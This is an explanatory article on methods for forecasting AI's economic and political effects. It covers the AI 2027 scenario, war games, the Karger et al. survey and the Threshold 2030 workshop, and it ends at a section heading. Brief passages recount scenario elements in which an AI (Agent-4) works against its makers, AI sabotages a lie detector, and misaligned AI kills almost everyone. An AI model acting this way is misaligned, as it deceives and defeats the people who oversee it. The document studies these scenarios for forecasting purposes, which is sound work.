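# Forecasting AI's Economic and Political Effects: Scenarios Built on Given Capabilities Compared with Forecasts That Start from AI Progress

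## What is being forecast, and by whom

Economists, AI researchers, think tanks and professional forecasters estimate how AI will affect the economy and politics, including employment, economic growth, the distribution of wealth and government policy. Some first predict what AI systems will be able to do, then work out the consequences. Others take one or more levels of AI capability as given and ask economists, political experts and general forecasters what would follow.

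Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compare this with a projection from the Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting model at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise the size of the US economy by just 1.5% by 2035. They point out that every such estimate combines a forecast of what AI can do with a forecast of how much people will use it, and that public debate often conflates these forecasts with the question of what governments should do.

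An answer to the unemployment question therefore contains at least three forecasts. The first is of capability, meaning which jobs or parts of jobs AI systems will be able to do by 2030, and how cheaply and reliably. The second is of diffusion, meaning how widely firms and people will actually use those systems. A firm may decline to hand its payroll to a system that could run it because of the law, old software, or customers who want to speak to a person. The third is of the response. Displaced workers look for other jobs, firms with lower costs may cut prices and hire elsewhere, the Federal Reserve may cut interest rates, and Congress may pay for retraining or restrict the technology.

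Some invented numbers show how these assumptions combine. Suppose unemployment would be 4% without AI, and that by 2030 AI can do the jobs of 20% of workers, employers have replaced a quarter of those workers, and 60% of the people replaced have found other work. Then 5% of workers have lost a job to AI, 2% are still looking, and unemployment is about 6%. If employers replace half instead of a quarter, unemployment is about 8%. If AI can do half of all jobs and employers replace half of those workers, it is about 14%, which is inside Amodei's range. But a forecaster who believes AI will be able to do half of all jobs can still arrive at 6% by supposing employers will have replaced only a tenth of those workers by then.

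Politics comes last in this chain, but it also affects the earlier steps. A government facing 8% unemployment might bar AI from some occupations, which would slow diffusion, or limit the development of stronger systems, which would hold back capability. Predicting what a government will do also differs from judging what it should do. Karger and colleagues asked people how six policies would affect the economy and whether they supported them. Whether Congress will pass any of the six is a separate forecast, closer to the work of political scientists than economists.

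Forecasters often use measures other than unemployment. GDP growth is the yearly increase, after inflation, in the value of everything a country produces. Total factor productivity growth is the part of that increase that extra labor and capital do not account for, so economists look to it for the effect of better technology. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

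It matters a good deal whether a forecast is about participation or unemployment, because people who stop looking for work leave the labor force and are not counted as unemployed. US participation is about 62%, so of every 100 adults, 62 are in the labor force. If 2.5 of the 62 are looking for work, unemployment is 4%. If five of the others lost their jobs to AI and gave up looking, participation would fall to 57%, a very large drop, but unemployment would rise only to 4.4%. Karger and colleagues ask about participation, so their results do not directly test Amodei's forecast.

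### Premises, scenarios and conditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast, such as "unemployment will be 5% in 2030", takes account of everything the forecaster thinks may happen, including the chances that AI stalls or advances quickly. A conditional forecast predicts an outcome assuming a stated premise holds, for example "unemployment will be 8% in 2030 if AI can do all clerical work by then". A scenario describes one possible future as a connected series of events, with or without a probability attached. For example, AI agents might take over clerical work in 2028, unemployment might reach 8% a year later, and Congress might respond with a wage subsidy before the election.

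The "if" clause in that conditional forecast is a capability premise, a statement of what AI systems can do by a given date. Participants accept it for the exercise whether or not they expect it to come true. In the strongest premise that Karger and colleagues used, AI systems in 2030 can outdo all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. A capability counts only if an AI system can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human. Karger and colleagues told participants that the premises describe capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. The distinction matters because a premise in which AI *has replaced* half of all clerical workers would already settle much of the unemployment forecast.

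Conditional forecasts bring out disagreements that unconditional ones conceal. Imagine two forecasters who both expect 5% unemployment in 2030, and who both expect 4% if AI progress is modest. Ana thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and would bring 6% unemployment. Ben gives it a 10% chance but thinks it would bring 14%. Their averages come out the same:

- Ana: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 4% = 5%
- Ben: 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%

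The forecasters seem to agree when asked only for a number for 2030, but they are eight points apart when asked to suppose rapid progress. A forecaster's unconditional average should equal the sum of their averages for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Most surveys collect medians (the value a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of), and the unconditional median only has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians. Karger and colleagues checked participants' answers for this kind of consistency and invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them.

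A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate what AI causes. Ben's 14% may include the effects of a recession he expects to accompany rapid progress, or of bad luck that would have happened anyway. Estimating AI's share requires a separate question.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a system completes with 50% success. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization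 tasks, but they are weaker where the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the results useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier.

A time horizon does not translate directly into an unemployment rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human completion times come from people new to the task, such as a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have no clear test of success.

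OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, AI agents working alone succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These are OpenAI's own estimates and cover a single employer that is unusually willing to use AI, so they are not directly comparable with METR's. Still, 46% at two to four hours is far short of METR's 50% at 27 hours. The trend looks much more like METR's. In March the same two rates were 23% and 13%, so by October agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones seven months before.

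### Who makes the forecasts

AI forecasters specialise in AI progress. They know the systems, the tests and the trends, and some of those trends have held up well under scrutiny. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed stronger people on its harder tasks, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could change the doubling time too.

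AI forecasters tend to lack contact with the places where AI has its effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that they have relied on tests that a computer can grade as pass or fail, which favors well-defined tasks over messy real work. Naam estimates that the length of real tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would imply. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but the criticism concerns how capability turns into use, where an AI forecaster's training helps least.

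Domain experts specialize in the field being affected. They include economists and, for questions about how governments will react, political scientists. Economists know how labor markets absorbed earlier technologies, and they have base rates, meaning records of how often or how much something has happened in comparable past cases. They also know that even very powerful technologies can take decades to change national statistics. Economic theory is less conclusive than an outsider might expect. In the standard models, as Karger and colleagues note, rapid technological change can raise or lower employment in the short run and leaves it unchanged in the long run, partly because automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks more valuable.

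Employment data have not settled the matter either. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found a 13% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but that fall was largely unrelated to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI.

Economists can also be out of date on AI. In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. They started from other researchers' estimates of which tasks GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could do. Their reasoning about the economy may be sound, but current AI systems are far more capable than GPT-4.

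Generalists, such as investment analysts, budget officials and many think-tank researchers, forecast or analyse economics and politics broadly without being AI specialists. Their advantage is that they are used to weighing many forces at once. To forecast the 2030 unemployment rate, for example, they have to consider interest rates, immigration, trade and the next election as well as AI. Their disadvantage is that they depend on other people to know what AI can do and the details of how an industry would adopt it.

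Superforecasters are people with a verified record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Most of the superforecasters Karger and colleagues recruited had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The rest had done very well on a public forecasting site. Researchers found that the tournament's best forecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck does not explain their record. But that record is in geopolitics, mostly on questions that were resolved within about a year. Nobody can yet show how well their accuracy carries over to forecasts of the economy in 2030, let alone 2050.

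These categories do not always match the labels in published studies. The "AI experts" in Karger and colleagues' survey are 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. They know the technology or the politics around it, but neither job requires them to forecast AI progress or gives them a track record of doing it well.

### Two orders of work

In capability-first forecasting, forecasters predict AI progress and then derive its social and economic effects, with the same people usually doing both. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. This approach lets forecasters account for how those effects change AI progress in turn. For example, AI revenue might pay for more computing power, or a frightened government might step in, and either could change the next year's AI. The drawbacks are that AI experts also have to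 forecast unemployment and the behavior of Congress, and that any error in the capability forecast carries over into the forecasts based on it.

Premise-based forecasting means giving participants one or more premises about what AI can do and asking them to forecast the economic and political consequences. Karger and colleagues used this method in their 2026 survey of economists and four other groups. It lets an economist estimate what unemployment would be if AI could do all clerical work, without predicting whether it will. The answers yield a forecast for 2030 only if someone also assigns probabilities to the premises. The method also leaves out the economy's effects on AI progress, because the premise fixes what AI can do regardless of what happens to investment or regulation.

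Supporters of the two approaches are divided on three questions. The first is whether experts disagree mainly about AI's capabilities or about its effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about capabilities and largely share the same economic logic. If so, Ana's and Ben's forecasts would converge once both accepted the same premise, and forecasters should focus on AI progress. Karger and colleagues conclude from their survey that experts disagree mainly about effects. If they are right, the effects of a given level of AI most need study.

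Economists who accept a premise may not reason from it. An economist told to suppose that AI outperforms every clerical worker might work out how firms would respond, or might take the growth rate of the past few decades and raise it slightly. The two methods can produce similar forecasts, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which one the economist used.

One kind of forecast is easier to check than the other, which complicates any comparison of their accuracy so far. Anyone can score an unconditional forecast of unemployment in 2030 once the 2030 figure is out, but a forecast of unemployment under rapid AI progress can be scored only if rapid progress happens. If it doesn't, there is no outcome to compare with Ben's 14%.

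## Starting from AI progress: how AI 2027 was written

Forecasters who start from AI progress argue that nobody can foresee AI's effects on jobs or politics without knowing what the systems will be able to do, and when. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* illustrates this with job retraining. Most workers displaced by machines in the past settled into new kinds of jobs, so a government might plan to retrain people again. If AI can do all office work as well as people can, displaced office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want to deal with a person. Whether that works depends on how many such jobs exist and how soon automated researchers develop robots that can do the manual work too. An accountant who retrains as an electrician has a career if good robots arrive twenty years after office AI, but has barely finished the course if they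 arrive two years after. Forecasters can't work out how long that gap will be from the history of tractors and computers.

They also argue that writing a dated story brings out consequences that a general argument would miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gave the journalist Jasmine Sun examples in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Writing a scenario in 2021 made Kokotajlo think about what happens once everyone talks to chatbots. Kokotajlo reasoned that users would ask about the chatbots' feelings and opinions, companies would train them to give safe answers, and users would find those answers dull and demand more personality. A later, unpublished scenario led to the prediction that once one AI company pulls ahead, its rivals have a reason to call for safety regulation, because rules would slow the leader. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies do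 this in July 2027.

### The 2021 scenario

The method goes back to an online workshop in June 2021 that Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organized for AI Impacts, a small group that forecasts AI. Under the plan in *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021), participants would write plausible histories of the future, read one another's, and object to anything implausible, for example by asking whether the US government would really do nothing at that point. They would then revise and repeat the process. Kokotajlo remembers that many people wrote fiction about a day in someone's life, while others wrote timelines with dates.

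Kokotajlo spent about two months of half-time work on a timeline of this kind and posted it in August 2021 as *What 2026 looks like*, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on up to 2026. Each year is therefore a forecast conditional on all the invented years before it. Kokotajlo worked forward to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do. The post includes a caveat that much of the detail is made up and that the real world would probably diverge from it quickly.

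The technology forecast held up well. Kokotajlo foresaw popular chatbots, training runs costing more than $100 million, and American limits on chip exports to China. He got some dates wrong, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo put the chip restrictions in mid-2024 and AI's first win against people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The economic forecast was cautious. In the scenario's 2026, AI assistants do useful paid work and the stock market soars, but some workers lose their jobs much as in earlier waves of automation, and the world economy grows no faster than before.

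The political forecast was the least accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to divide the internet by 2026 into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Alexander counts the predicted rise in AI propaganda as a miss. The scenario also has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. One scenario by one person is weak evidence, but these errors are what one would expect from a forecaster who had followed AI closely for years.

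### Building AI 2027

*AI 2027* took five people working full time for more than half a year. They included Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded an AI policy advocacy group, and Romeo Dean specializes in the supply of AI chips. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

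*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to 2030. Its AI systems, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, take over more and more of the company's research, so each generation arrives faster than the last. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of the systems and stays a few months behind. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

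The team published separate forecasts for the technical parts of the story. One is about when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. The team started from METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the doubling kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. The team then allowed for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

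AI 2027's takeoff forecast covers how fast AI improves once it is doing AI research. For each milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people three years and AI makes research ten times faster, the step takes less than four months. With this method, the scenario goes from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December.

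A critic reviewing *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine agrees that superhuman coders are coming but disputes how much they would speed up research. AI companies are already short of computing power for experiments, and automated coders would use some of the same chips. The critic therefore expects the first superhuman coders to make research between 20% and three times faster, compared with four to five times faster in the scenario.

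The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025. Many times, they reached the end, scrapped the story and started over. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They considered everything after that much less certain, and thought the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. More than 100 people commented on the December 2024 draft.

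When the story reached 2027, the team stopped to play war games, in which 8 to 14 people each take a role and pursue its interests for about four hours. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, because the team regards that as the last moment in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". All the games start from the same AI capabilities but end very differently. In some, governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate into a world war. Some of the variation comes from whether the AI follows human intentions, but much of it comes from the players' decisions. Even a perfect capability forecast up to April 2027 would therefore leave the politics after that date very uncertain.

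Kokotajlo's favorite example of what the games add is the lie detector. In one game, players suggested having their AI systems, by then slightly better than human researchers and fifty times as fast, design a reliable one, which the team had not thought of. It made a treaty between the US and China easier to enforce, because each side could ask the other's leaders every day whether anyone was cheating, and it is hard to cheat without the leadership knowing. The president also used the detector to test officials' loyalty. Many turned out to be disloyal, and the crisis that followed included a coup and a countercoup.

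The published scenario gives lie detectors a smaller role in US–China relations. In a footnote to one of the endings, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the White House could use lie detectors to convince Beijing that China's own AI is treacherous. They point out that China would not trust a detector built by American AI, and that Chinese AI might sabotage a Chinese one. The war game revealed a possibility the team had missed, but they needed further argument to work out how much it mattered.

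*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a more transparent system and people stay in control, though a small group holds most of the power.

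The team wrote the race ending first, asking at each step what seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was harder to write, they explain in the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes*, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That is closer to the backward method Kokotajlo had tried to avoid in 2021. The slowdown ending, which is also the one that includes the 2028 election, is therefore better evidence of how things could go well than of how likely that is.

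### Politics and the economy in the scenario

Sun noticed that the team had published detailed forecasts of computing power, timelines and takeoff but no political forecast, although much of the plot depends on politics. Kokotajlo replied that the team had consulted think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy specialists in Washington, among others, and that nobody knew how things were shaping up. "We just picked the best guess and ran with that," he said, adding that they were not at all confident that Vice President JD Vance would even run in 2028. The team avoided predicting the 2024 election by publishing after it. In an early draft, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, became law. When that did not happen, the team switched to a story with no meaningful regulation.

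AI 2027 has several long supplements of technical forecasts, but it explains in a single footnote why Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain. The team thought them too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The team also published a forecast for chips but none for the labor market, although the economist Anton Korinek is among the named reviewers.

The table below lists the main economic and political events alongside the AI systems of the time. The 2028 rows come from the scenario's "slowdown" ending.

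| Date | AI systems | Jobs and markets | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | Stocks are up 30% for the year; junior programmers struggle | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| July 2027 | The public can use an AI that is better than a typical OpenBrain employee | Companies almost stop hiring new programmers | OpenBrain's net approval is −35% |
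| October 2027 | OpenBrain has an AI that is better than any human at AI research | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024; unemployment has risen by a point in a year | 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem |
| March 2028 | AI is better than top experts at nearly every cognitive task | Job losses accelerate | The Vice President trails badly; all candidates support a safety net |
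| November 2028 | Superintelligence is in public use | GDP and tax revenue grow extremely fast | The Vice President wins easily after a treaty with China |

Some of these events depend on the capability timeline much more than others. The job figures for October 2027 depend just as much on an assumption about the labor market. Suppose a fifth of American workers had remote jobs in 2024. If AI does a quarter of those jobs, it has taken over 5% of all jobs, but unemployment in the scenario has risen by only one point. If most of those losses are recent, about four in five of the displaced workers must have found other work or stopped looking. If only half had, unemployment would be up by 2.5 points with the same AI capabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that AI has also created some new jobs and that economists disagree about its effects, but they don't explain why the rise is one point.

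The election result depends heavily on dates. The Vice President trails badly in March 2028 and leads by five points in September, largely because superintelligence arrives in April and the US and China announce a treaty in July. The election date stays fixed even if AI progress runs late. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. As a crude check, slowing the whole story to that pace from its publication in April 2025 puts the treaty between November 2028 and the end of 2029, too late to help the Vice President. Election day would then correspond to some point between October 2027 and June 2028 in the story, when the public is angry about AI, so a delay of just 10% could change the winner.

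The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. In the August update they estimated when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. These dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. The 2028 election falls in the middle of that range.

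The economy also affects the timeline. OpenBrain can afford its research computers because investors and customers expect AI to replace a lot of labor. The Inference Magazine critic argues that slower automation would mean less revenue, fewer chips for research, and slower AI progress, which would slow automation further. Higher revenue than forecast would speed up both AI progress and automation. A wrong guess about how quickly firms adopt AI would also shift the scenario's capability dates.

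For growth after 2027, the AI Futures Project relied mainly on physical comparisons. It notes that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and reasons that a robot economy managed by superintelligence might reproduce itself about that fast. The human economy takes about twenty years to double. In the scenario, growth speeds up by a factor of about 30 within a few years. This forecast depends on a political one, in which the United States and China waive the usual rules in special economic zones to keep up in an arms race, so permits and local opposition don't get in the way.

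Some of the scenario's politics could be disputed even if its capability forecast were perfect. In the race ending, the oversight committee is "jubilant" at the chance to beat China, and the President turns down a treaty offer. The Inference Magazine critic calls this extremely unrealistic, arguing that great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence and would want to verify each other's capabilities. Specialists in nuclear strategy are better placed than AI forecasters to judge that argument.

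### Workshops for writing scenarios

Lifland also helped run a scenario workshop that other groups can copy. Each participant writes a story in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In groups of three, participants then read, discuss and revise the stories. They also answer conditional questions, such as when they would expect superintelligence if the first three stages of a story came true, and how likely it would then be that humans lose control of the future or that the future goes well. If a reader expects superintelligence in 2040, and still does assuming the first two stages come true, but says 2029 once the third is added, the reader and the writer know that they should argue about the third stage.

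Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. The form did not measure accuracy. Dean also helped run a six-hour version for a student group, which replaced the questions about superintelligence and doom with forecasts of scores on seven AI tests. The organizers decided afterwards that about three tests would have been enough.

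Kokotajlo has used a shorter format, with three hours to write and one hour to read. The organizers taped the stories to a wall in order of how fast AI advances in them, so people could walk along and see where they differed. Kokotajlo also suggests that people who disagree with part of *AI 2027* accept the story up to that point and write their own continuation. This is close to premise-based forecasting. A political scientist, for instance, could take the AI timeline as a capability premise and rewrite only the politics. But when the team held a contest for alternative scenarios, they received only about 15, and Kokotajlo considered most of them poor. When Sun asked whose scenarios the team would most like to see, Kokotajlo mostly named people at AI companies.

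### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also uses scenarios to test policies, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved is already doing what best serves their interests. If no one can write such a story, the proposal is probably bad. Scenario planning is a related practice, but it aims to prepare for a range of possible futures rather than test a single plan.

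One of the group's examples is a law that makes AI companies strictly liable for the harm their systems cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose in autumn 2027 between continuing with an AI that it suspects of treachery and letting China take the lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice, so the law does little at the most dangerous moment. The group concedes that people who worry mainly about criminals misusing AI would start from a different scenario, in which courts can still hold companies responsible and liability could do a lot of good.

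The result of the test therefore depends on the scenario. A policy that fails in a two-year race with China might work well if AI progress took twenty years, and the group recommends looking for policies that work in many plausible futures. It also accepts that one good story is not enough to recommend a policy. It compares such a story to a construction company's blueprint, which a client can reasonably demand before awarding a contract but which alone doesn't win the job.

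The test also requires good judgment about how governments behave. One reader objected that the question about interests doesn't work for leaders like Donald Trump, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls as policies that serve no national interest. Under the group's rule, a writer can have people act against their interests if the story gives an explicit reason.

### AI 2040: a plan in the form of a scenario

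In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes what they think should happen. They call it Plan A and stress that it is not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but do think they can slow it down so that the world is ready.

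Writing the plan as a story led the team to change it. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realized that neither could rely on such a deal without technology for checking that the other was complying. Much of that technology does not exist yet, so they added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story, and it has become one of their policy priorities.

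Even with the delay, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s in the team's own economic model, or about 70% a year. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains. These forecasts are conditional on a policy, so they apply only if the two governments reach the agreement and keep to it. Critics can question whether the plan would work and whether governments would adopt it.

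Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, wants readers to hold politicians to the same standard. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, he suggests that when a politician proposes a ban on data centers or a job retraining program, people should ask whether the politician has a vision of where it all ends up, and whether that vision is as good as Plan A.

Tóth Csaba, a reader who admired the detail of *AI 2040*, thought its political assumptions needed more work. In the story, political leaders have accepted by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. Csaba thought most politicians regarded the two as separate issues. Csaba also asked why the US government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how much legal power it already has. At the least, Csaba wanted the team to list the political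 assumptions the plan relies on.

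## Starting from given capabilities: an economists' workshop and a market analysts' scenario

The *AI 2027* team had to forecast both AI progress and a presidential election. In premise-based forecasting, the organizers specify what AI can do and leave the rest to the forecasters.

The main advantage of taking capabilities as given is that participants don't have to agree on when AI will arrive. Suppose one economist expects AI that can do all office work in 2029 and another expects it in 2060. If asked about unemployment in 2030, they will probably spend the meeting arguing about AI. If both assume such AI exists, they can instead discuss how fast employers would use it and where laid-off office workers would go. A labor economist can draw on decades of data about how long laid-off workers take to find new jobs and how much less those jobs pay.

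Results of this kind can also remain useful when the predicted dates are wrong, unlike the election result in *AI 2027*. For example, an estimate of how employers would respond to AI that can do all clerical work is still useful if that AI arrives two years late.

Asking about several premises also shows whether a conclusion holds under all of them. For example, a panel might discuss wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a laid-off worker takes a worse-paid job. The panel might find that this insurance helps if AI stays near its current level or can do half of all office work, but becomes unaffordable if AI can do nearly every job. A government could then adopt it now and watch for signs of the third case. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends that policymakers test their plans against a range of futures in this way. Its five scenarios range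 from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

### Threshold 2030

The research group Convergence Analysis and the forecasting site Metaculus tried this with 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024. The attendees of the conference, called Threshold 2030, came from universities such as MIT and Stanford, from the OECD and the UN, and from AI companies including OpenAI. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *Conference Report*, describe the three capability premises, each about AI in 2030:

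- **Scenario 1:** AI systems are better versions of the language models of 2024. They mostly respond to directions from people and don't take the initiative.
- **Scenario 2:** AI systems outperform people on 95% of well-scoped tasks. They are worse than people at combining tasks, handling varied responsibilities and communicating, and they still need oversight.
- **Scenario 3:** AI systems match or outperform people at all cognitive work and can serve as "drop-in" replacements in nearly all human jobs.

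Attendees set aside their own views about which of these was likely. Scenario 1 has the weakest premise for 2030, and today's systems already exceed it. In late 2026, AI agents can work alone on software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

In the first exercise, worldbuilding, each attendee wrote alone about what the economy and society would look like under each scenario. Together they produced more than 100 pages. For Scenario 1, they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative industries. For Scenario 3, their accounts went as far as 40% unemployment and a universal basic income. They expected transport and tech-heavy fields to automate early, and thought skilled manual workers and people in high-prestige jobs were more likely to use AI than to lose their jobs to it.

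In the milder accounts of politics, AI makes bureaucracies more efficient and helps analyze policy. In Scenario 3, AI systems might draft most of the political agenda while people make only the critical decisions. Attendees thought AI systems might gain a limited legal personality like a corporation's, and that voters would demand more redistribution and regulation.

One conclusion that held even under strong premises was that weak infrastructure and slow institutions would limit how widely people used AI. This is hard to reconcile with 40% unemployment by 2030, but that figure is the top of a range, and different attendees may have written the two accounts. Cheng and colleagues group the writing by theme, so it is hard to see what any one attendee expected from start to finish.

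On the second day, attendees chose one of five groups and drew causal diagrams. Each diagram ran from quantities anyone can measure, through intermediate causes, to an economic outcome. For example, the median length of a clinical trial in 2030 would reflect how regulators treat drugs that AI helped to test, which in turn would affect total factor productivity. If AI finds promising drugs ten times faster but trials still take years, patients see little benefit by 2030. Trial length is therefore an early sign of whether faster research will lead to growth.

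The diffusion group identified four main influences on how much cognitive work AI would take over: access to the models, regulation, the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work, and cost. The inequality group used the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. It worked through the example of transport, where owners of self-driving fleets might collect income that drivers earn now. The other groups covered productivity, the GDP of developing countries, and quality of life.

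The groups also predicted the values of their measurable quantities in 2030, assuming Scenario 3, and listed what would have to go right for a good outcome. Each group predicted different quantities, and none made predictions for all three scenarios.

For the forecasting exercise, attendees answered ten questions on the Metaculus website based on what they actually expected, not on the scenarios. By 2030 they expected 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers, and a 2% increase in global unemployment, which probably means two percentage points. They expected labor's share of world GDP to stay about the same and median income to keep growing roughly on trend. On a similar Metaculus question, *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024), which opened on the second day of the conference, 24 forecasters put the rate at 6.44%.

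The 40% and 6% figures can be consistent. Suppose an attendee thinks world unemployment would be 40% under Scenario 3 and 5.5% otherwise, and gives Scenario 3 a 3% chance of coming true by 2030. The attendee's average forecast is 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 5.5%, or about 6.5%. The median would be close to 5.5%, because a 3% chance of much higher unemployment barely changes a median.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the cautious numbers differently, concluding that attendees expected slow adoption to hold back AI's effects through 2030 even if capabilities advanced rapidly. The written accounts give this some support, but a simpler explanation fits the forecasts too: most attendees in 2024 didn't expect Scenario 3 by 2030. It's also possible that writing a story encourages people to imagine more dramatic effects than they would forecast numerically. To tell these explanations apart, the organizers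 would have had to ask attendees to estimate unemployment under each scenario and the probability of each scenario.

Metaculus has since partly adopted this approach. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives median forecasts for total US employment of +1% for 2027, −0.5% for 2030 and −4% for 2035. According to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Metaculus also asks what these forecasts would be if AI made no further progress, or if GDP grew strongly. Only the first condition is a premise about AI capabilities. AI may not be the cause of strong GDP growth, so forecasts that assume such growth are less informative about how AI affects jobs.

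The conference ended with a debate about labor's share of GDP in 2030. The side arguing for an increase said that AI would take time to spread, would make workers more productive, and would lower prices, so that wages bought more. The other side replied that AI was already replacing people in call centers and content creation instead of helping them, and that the replacement would speed up as AI improved. Most attendees came to expect a roughly stable share. Skeptics of a big change pointed out that the share had stayed flat even when the internet arrived. They were much less sure about the years after 2030.

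Attendees also wrote more than 80 forecasting questions of their own. One of the questions they considered most important was what percentage of workers AI will eventually replace entirely. The organizers came away thinking there was far too little research on specific policies for dealing with AI's economic effects.

### A memo from June 2028

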